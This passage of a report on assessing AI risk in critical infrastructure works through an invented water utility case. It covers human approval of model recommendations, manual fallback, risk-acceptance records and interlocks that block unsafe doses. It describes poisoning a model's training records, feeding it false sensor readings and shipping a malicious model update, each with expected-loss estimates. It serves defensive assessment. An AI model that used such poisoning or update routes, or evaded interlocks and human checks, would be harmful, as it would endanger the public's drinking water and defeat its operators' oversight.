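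Operators can make human approval a stronger safeguard. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely less blindly on an AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Deciding first is feasible for a weekly maintenance plan but too slow for an alarm. GridOptions, a tool described in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), offers grid staff several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves the choice to them. Seeing several plans gives staff a reason to compare them, but all the plans can be wrong if they rest on the same false measurements.

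Reducing the other demands on staff may also help. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a simulated chemical plant. People whose alarms were ranked by priority made fewer errors during a flood of alarms, but ranking made no significant difference in two calmer scenarios. Most participants were engineering students, so experienced operators might gain less.

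CISA's advice to ask for explanations of AI decisions has weaker support. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people accept an AI's recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. "Sensor 4 reads 9 mm/s" is therefore a useful explanation if a technician can walk over and verify the reading. CISA calls it an open question whether explanation tools are good enough for OT.

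An operator can also measure how well staff approval works at its own plant. In a simulator, a tester mixes 20 unsafe recommendations in with normal ones and counts how many the staff accept. If they accept 6, the assessor can use 30% as a rough estimate of the chance that staff will accept an unsafe recommendation. If they accept none, the true rate could still be as high as 14% with 95% confidence, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. Staff who know they are being tested will probably do better than they would on an ordinary night.

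### Keeping a way back

Human approval and manual fallback both depend on people who can still run the plant. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labour gradually and leave fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and argue that the stakes are higher now.

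Their central recommendation is to build in resilience now, using established practices for reducing the risks of new technology, before changing course becomes too difficult and expensive. They address it to federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies. Standards and defences are still immature, so expensive detection software bought today may be obsolete in three years. This concern applies much less to a contractual right to switch a feature off, or to keeping the manual controls and the people who know how to use them. These measures cost little to keep and are hard to bring back, particularly where equipment stays in service for decades.

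Pendleton and colleagues also stress that the dependence is mutual, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid company uses a model in a distant data centre to plan its recovery from blackouts, a blackout may disable the data centre or the connection to it. In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky recommends mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on. The grid company could start by cutting the connection during an exercise to see whether staff can still produce a restoration plan.

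### Accepting the remaining risk

Some risk always remains, and a named person should accept it in writing. CISA asks for clear responsibilities and for commitment from senior leaders, including the chief executive and the head of information security. The person who signs should be answerable for the service and able to pay for more protection. A project leader whose bonus depends on the model going live is a poor choice, and so is the supplier. The assessor should supply the evidence and leave the decision to someone else.

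The operator should set the criterion before it sees the ratings. When the likelihood is a guess, it makes sense to have one rule that ignores likelihood and another that uses the unfavourable end of the range. The island's company might decide on these:

- No attack through the model may kill anyone, or leave more than 1,000 homes without power for over six hours in total.
- For smaller harms, the expected loss at the top of the likelihood range must stay below €10,000 a year.

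With the cut-out installed, the expected loss is at most 1% × €200,000 = €2,000 a year, so the generator easily meets the second rule. The company would have approved the system if it had looked only at expected loss. However, the generator fails the first rule because a damaged bearing would still take it out of service for two weeks, and in winter 8,000 homes would lose power in turns. Insurance could cover the €200,000 but would not prevent the power cuts. The company has to arrange a hired generator for the winter or stop relying on the model during those months.

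The evidence should come from tests on the version the operator is about to use. CISA recommends testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, with real hardware where possible, and only then in production. The acceptance record for the generator could be short.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | Someone hides a worn bearing from the model in winter |
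| Version | Hash of the installed weights, and the date of the tests |
| Evidence | The cut-out stopped the generator in every trial. Staff ran the plant for two days without the model |
| What remains | A two-week repair and a bill of about €200,000 |
| Condition | A hired generator is on site from November to March |
| Accepted by | The director of operations |
| Valid for | 12 months, or until an event on the list below |

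If the hire contract lapses, so does the acceptance. Somebody therefore has to check the condition every autumn.

### Events that should reopen the assessment

CISA advises operators to audit AI systems regularly, update their threat models with new kinds of attack, and hold review meetings with suppliers and staff. Reassessing the risks once a year is a sensible minimum, but some changes require a reassessment sooner.

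| Event | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model behaves as it did in the tests | Tests of behaviour and of resistance to false inputs |
| Supplier update | The inventory and the list of outside connections are complete | The comparison of outputs on old readings, and the check of network logs |
| New authority for the model | A person can stop a bad output | The consequence ratings and the acceptance |
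| New attack technique | The reasons for excluding threats, and the estimated effort | The list of excluded threats and the attack potential scores |
| Incident at this plant or a similar one | The safeguards work, and attempts are rare | The likelihoods, and a test of the safeguard that failed |

New authority is the easiest change to miss because the software may stay the same. If a manager cuts the time planners have to object to the generator's repair bookings from two days to two hours, the model gains authority at weekends, because its bookings can become final while no planner is at work.

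Repeating the whole assessment after each event would be unworkable for a model that the operator retrains every quarter. The risk acceptance can instead list a short set of tests and remain in force if the new version passes them. A failure, or a change that the tests do not cover, leads to a fuller review. The operator also needs to make sure that news of each event reaches the assessors. The purchasing department, for example, may receive a supplier's update notice without knowing that it matters to them.

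### How a stale assessment reveals itself

Most outdated assessments contain a statement that someone can disprove in a few minutes. For example, the hash in the acceptance record may differ from that of the installed model, or the component may be recorded as containing no language model although its latest release notes list a chat function. The person named as responsible may have left, or the newest test result may be older than the last update.

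Logs can also show that an estimate of likelihood is out of date, if the assessors recorded the chance of an attempt separately. Suppose they expected one attempt every 20 years and the logs show two in a single year. If the estimate were right and the attempts were independent, that would happen in only about one year in 800. The estimate was probably too low, or the attempts were part of one campaign, and in either case the assessors should review the estimate. An empty log is harder to interpret, so they should first check that it still records the events they are counting.

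Other signs that an assessment needs revising appear only in the control room. A reviewer can ask the night shift what they do when the model gives no prediction, and when they last did it. If the assessment describes a manual inspection with a hand-held meter and nobody on the shift knows where the meter is, the consequence ratings are already wrong, because they assume the shift can carry out that inspection.

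## A worked assessment of a water utility's control-room model

This section works through one invented case, from setting the scope to making a decision. All figures for the utility and its model are illustrative, and a real utility would have to estimate its own. Public accounts of intrusions at American waterworks help keep the case realistic.

The utility serves 400,000 people from two treatment plants. A machine-learning model reads flows, tank levels, water temperature and chlorine measurements, and recommends pump speeds and chlorine doses every hour. Control-room staff accept or reject each recommendation. The supplier retrains the model every month on the plants' records and sends the new version as an update.

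### Scope and assets

The assessment must determine whether staff can keep using the model's recommendations and which protection to buy first. Too little chlorine lets germs survive, and too much can make people ill. Wrong pump speeds can burst a main or lower the pressure, which may let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

The main assets are the plant records (including laboratory results that staff type in), the live sensor readings, the model's weights, the update channel and the settings that staff send to the pumps. The assessment boundary includes the supplier's training computers, which the utility cannot inspect, and the modems at remote pumping stations, but excludes the billing system. CISA (2026) warned in July that modems installed by suppliers or integrators may not appear in a utility's documents, so the assessors visit the stations to check for them.

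### What an intrusion in Florida shows

Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes an incident at a waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, on 5 February 2021. Someone took remote control of a screen and raised the setting for lye, which regulates acidity, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the cursor move and immediately changed the setting back. The change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the drinking water. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) reports that, according to the city manager, acidity alarms would have alerted staff in time even if nobody had seen the cursor.

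The software accepted such an extreme value because the plant's groundwater varies and staff need a wide range of settings. The hypothetical utility should check whether its own software also accepts extreme chlorine settings.

The way staff noticed the change is less reassuring, because they saw the cursor moving, and an unsafe recommendation from a model would appear in its usual place on the screen without that sign. Idaho National Laboratory counted 21 signs that someone could have noticed before the lye setting changed, most of them connected with the remote access. A malicious model update would produce few of these because it would arrive by an approved route.

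The Oldsmar incident is weaker evidence about attackers because, according to CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, the FBI could not confirm that it began with a targeted intrusion. The assessors therefore use it when considering safeguards but exclude it from their estimates of how often attacks are attempted.

### Three threats and their ranges

| Threat | Actor and access | Act and effect |
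|---|---|---|
| Poisoned plant records | An employee with a grievance who can edit laboratory results | Changes results over several months, so that the retrained model recommends too little chlorine in warm weather |
| Manipulated sensor inputs | An intruder who gets in through a pumping station's modem | Sends false chlorine or tank readings, so that the model recommends a wrong setting that day |
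| Compromised supplier update | A criminal group that has broken into the supplier | Replaces the monthly update with a version that recommends unsafe settings at both plants |

*Baseline Information on Malevolent Acts for Community Water Systems* (2024), from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), uses the water industry's formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. In this report's terms, that is the chance of an attempt, times the chance that it succeeds, times the loss. For this model, an attempt succeeds if it gets past every safeguard, including the staff who approve the settings. The loss includes customers' costs as well as the utility's. The assessors rate injuries separately. Where utilities are unsure of a value, EPA lets them analyse a low and a high one.

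EPA also notes that there is no comprehensive database for estimating how often attacks on water systems occur. All the ranges below are therefore judgements, some better supported than others.

For *poisoned records*, the assessors start from EPA's default for physical sabotage, 1% to 10% a year. They guess that an attack on the records is a fifth as likely, which gives 0.2% to 2% a year. The attack's chance of success depends on whether anyone compares the typed results with the laboratory's printouts, and they estimate it at 10% to 50%. A slow change could go unnoticed for a summer, and they estimate the loss at $0.5 million to $10 million.

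*Manipulated sensor inputs* have a higher chance of an attempt, 1% to 10%, because attackers are already reaching this kind of equipment. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports incidents at utilities in at least seven states since 27 July. Those attackers mostly changed passwords and network addresses, which locked staff out. Falsifying a reading convincingly is harder, so the low estimate for the chance of success is 5%, but it could be 50% if the model relies on one chlorine sensor. The loss is $0.1 million to $2 million, since a false reading usually affects one site and staff take water samples by hand every day.

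The *supplier update* could harm both plants at once, and a supplier with many customers is an attractive target. The FBI makes a related point about the July attacks, whose victims had similar network set-ups from third parties. The assessors put the chance of an attempt at 0.5% to 5% and the chance of success at 20% to 60%. The loss would be $1 million to $20 million, or $2.50 to $50 for each person served.

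Recent incidents suggest that the low ends of the loss ranges are realistic. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that staff in Braham, Minnesota, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Nobody lost water, because the town's tower usually holds enough for two days. Incidents elsewhere led to floods and boil-water notices, but the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI says officials found no evidence of unsafe drinking water. The incidents don't provide similar support for the high ends, which involve an attacker who picks believable settings and is not discovered for days.

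### Expected losses that overlap

Multiplying the three low ends gives the lowest expected loss, and multiplying the three high ends gives the highest. For the supplier update, these are

0.005 × 0.20 × $1,000,000 = $1,000 a year

0.05 × 0.60 × $20,000,000 = $600,000 a year

| Threat | Chance of attempt per year | Chance of success | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | 0.2–2% | 10–50% | $0.5–10 million | $100–100,000 |
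| Manipulated sensors | 1–10% | 5–50% | $0.1–2 million | $50–100,000 |
| Supplier update | 0.5–5% | 20–60% | $1–20 million | $1,000–600,000 |

The estimates don't show which risk is greatest. The update has the highest lower and upper figures, but the ranges overlap from $1,000 to $100,000. The true figure could be near $5,000 for the update and near $50,000 for the records, which would make the records ten times as large a risk.

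A simulation shows how uncertain the ranking is. It assumes that each input range is 90% likely to contain the true value, that the inputs vary independently, and that their curves have the same shape as in the generator example. The update ranks above the poisoned records in about 88% of draws and above the manipulated sensors in about 91%. The records rank above the sensors in about 57%, which is close to chance. The utility can reasonably look at the update first, but it has no basis for ordering the other two.

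The range for the update spans a factor of 600. The chance of an attempt contributes a factor of 10, the chance of success a factor of 3 and the loss a factor of 20. The simulation gives a narrower 90% range because all three inputs are rarely at the same end of their ranges together, but that range, about $3,400 to $175,000, still spans a factor of about 50.

### Adding an interlock outside the model

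An *interlock* is a device that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. The utility considers a conventional interlock that keeps pump and chlorine settings within fixed limits, no matter who or what requests a change. After Oldsmar, CISA recommended physical safeguards of this kind, such as a chemical pump or tank too small to deliver a dangerous dose, gearing on valves, and pressure switches. It noted that these safeguards suit small utilities, which can plan for the worst case without much cybersecurity expertise.

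A small pump prevents overdosing, but an attacker can also make the model recommend too little chlorine, which is harder for customers to taste. The interlock therefore needs a lower limit, with a standby pump that delivers a fixed dose if the main pump's dose falls below that limit. Suppose the plants have needed between 1.2 and 2.6 milligrams of chlorine per litre over the past five years. Limits of 1 and 3 would allow for an unusual summer and still exclude anything like the change at Oldsmar. A pressure switch can set similar limits for the pumps.

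With the interlock, the assessors put the loss from a compromised update at $0.2 million to $1 million. It does not fall to zero, because the utility would still have to investigate, flush some pipes and run the plants without the model, and a bad setting inside the limits can do some harm. The chances of an attempt and of success stay the same, so the expected loss becomes

0.005 × 0.20 × $200,000 = $200 a year

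0.05 × 0.60 × $1,000,000 = $30,000 a year

### Why the decision survives the uncertainty

Suppose the interlock costs $60,000 and lasts 15 years, which is $4,000 a year, and testing adds $2,000 a year, for a total of $6,000. If every low estimate is right, the interlock saves $800 a year, which is $5,200 less than it costs. With each input at the geometric mean of its low and high estimates, it saves about $22,000 a year. If every high estimate is right, it saves $570,000 a year, about a hundred times its annual cost.

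Even the $5,200 is probably not wasted, because the interlock also stops bad settings from other causes. An employee may type 20 instead of 2.0, or an intruder may bypass the model and change the dose directly, as at Oldsmar. If the interlock prevents one such event in 150 years, and that event would have cost an extra $800,000, the interlock pays for itself even with every estimate at its lowest.

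The interlock removes 80% of the expected loss if the low estimates of loss are right, and 95% if the high ones are, even though the ranges with and without it overlap between $1,000 and $30,000. Both ranges describe the same attack, with the same chances of an attempt and of success. If those chances are ten times lower than the assessors think, both expected losses fall by a factor of ten, and the percentage reduction stays the same.

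Other measures fail this test. Suppose an outside laboratory offers to test every monthly update for $18,000 a year, and the tests would halve an attack's chance of success. Without the interlock, they would save between $500 and $300,000 a year, so the right choice depends on a likelihood that nobody knows. With the interlock, they would save at most $15,000 a year, so the utility can decline the offer without a better estimate of the likelihood.

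### The fact most worth learning next

The utility should next find out how much damage settings within the limits could do. The assessors have not yet lowered their loss estimates for poisoned records or manipulated sensors, because a patient attacker might cause harm without reaching a limit. For example, a chlorine dose that stays just above the minimum through a hot August might leave too little chlorine at the far end of the network.

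Engineers can answer this question with a computer model of the pipes and a few weeks' work. They set the pumps and doses to the worst combinations the interlock allows and calculate what reaches customers, which requires no information about attackers. The answer applies to all three threats, and before the interlock, loss was the input with the widest range for each of them. The table shows the highest expected annual loss for two possible answers.

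| Worst loss inside the limits | Poisoned records | Manipulated sensors | Supplier update |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |

Suppose the next measure on the list is a set of independent chlorine sensors that costs $15,000 a year. If the worst loss from sensor manipulation is $200,000, the new sensors cannot pay for themselves by stopping false readings. If it is $1 million, they might, and sensor manipulation would have the highest possible loss of the three.

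The utility can learn how its own pipes behave. The exact chance of an attack on the supplier would also be useful to know, but the utility has no way to learn it this year.

### What to write in the record

Another person must be able to redo the arithmetic from the record and see which inputs are guesses. The entry for the supplier update could look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Component | Pump and chlorine model, November 2026 version, with the hash of its weights |
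| Role | Recommends settings every hour. Staff accept or refuse them |
| Threat | A criminal group that has broken into the supplier sends an update that recommends unsafe settings |
| Chance of attempt | 0.5–5% a year. Judgement of four people, with no incident data |
| Chance of success | 20–60%. Judgement, to be revised after a simulator exercise with staff in February |
| Loss | $1–20 million without the interlock, $0.2–1 million with it. Injuries rated separately |
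| Expected loss | $1,000–600,000 a year without the interlock, $200–30,000 with it |
| Ranking | Probably first before the interlock. The order of the other two threats is unknown |
| Decision | Install the interlock at both plants by 31 March 2027. Until then, a second person confirms any dose outside 1 to 3 milligrams per litre |
| Condition | Nobody can change the limits over a network. Staff test them twice a year |
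| Open question | The worst loss from settings inside the limits. The chief engineer reports by 30 April |
| Accepted by | Director of operations, with the date |
| Reopen if | An update fails its tests, the model gains authority to change settings itself, or a similar supplier reports a break-in |

The logs behind this record should separate the model's actions from people's. CISA advises giving an AI system a different identity in the logs from ordinary users and machines. Otherwise, after a bad dose, investigators may not be able to tell whether the model recommended it or an employee typed it.

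The utility must also include the model in the risk assessment that US law requires every five years. The last deadline for utilities of this size was 31 March 2025, and the next is in 2030. The supplier will retrain the model about 40 times before then, so the record needs its own, shorter timetable. The official form may also lead an assessor to leave the model out. PTRWA (2025), a North Carolina water authority's assessment, reproduces the form's advice to concentrate on hostile acts that are prevalent in the United States. Attacks on learned models are not prevalent there, but the utility should list them in the form's space for other acts.

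### Two mistakes that would have changed the result

*Using the official likelihood for the wrong event.* EPA recommends that every water utility enter 1 as the yearly likelihood of a cyberattack, because each can expect at least one attempt a year on average. That figure covers attempts of any kind on any of the utility's computers. If the assessors had used it as the likelihood of an attempt through the supplier's update and kept the chance of success at 20% to 60%, the expected loss with the interlock would have been $40,000 to $600,000 a year. The laboratory tests would then have appeared to save at least $20,000 a year, rather than the correct figure of at most $15,000, and the utility would have bought them for $18,000.

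The assessors can still use EPA's value on the official form if they apply its likelihood of 1 to an attempted cyberattack of any kind. Success then means that the attack takes the form of a malicious update and causes the loss. The chance of that is 0.1% to 3%, the product of the two original ranges, so the expected loss is the same.

*Counting a limit that the attacker can change.* The utility might have saved money by programming the limits into the controllers that run the pumps. The diagram would still show an interlock outside the model, and the assessors might still have recorded a loss of $0.2 million to $1 million. But the FBI reported that in the July attacks, at least one organisation found altered controller programs after noticing discrepancies at several sites. An attacker who can rewrite the limits can cause the original loss, so the upper figure would be $600,000 a year rather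 than the recorded $30,000.

The FBI recommends checking a controller's program and then keeping its key switch in the "run" position, which blocks changes to the program. The check comes first because the switch would also lock in a malicious program. A separate device with no network connection is safer still. Before anyone signs the record, a tester with full access to the control network should try to push the chlorine dose above 3 milligrams per litre and below 1, while the pump discharges into a test tank. If either attempt works, the assessors have to go back to the range without the interlock.
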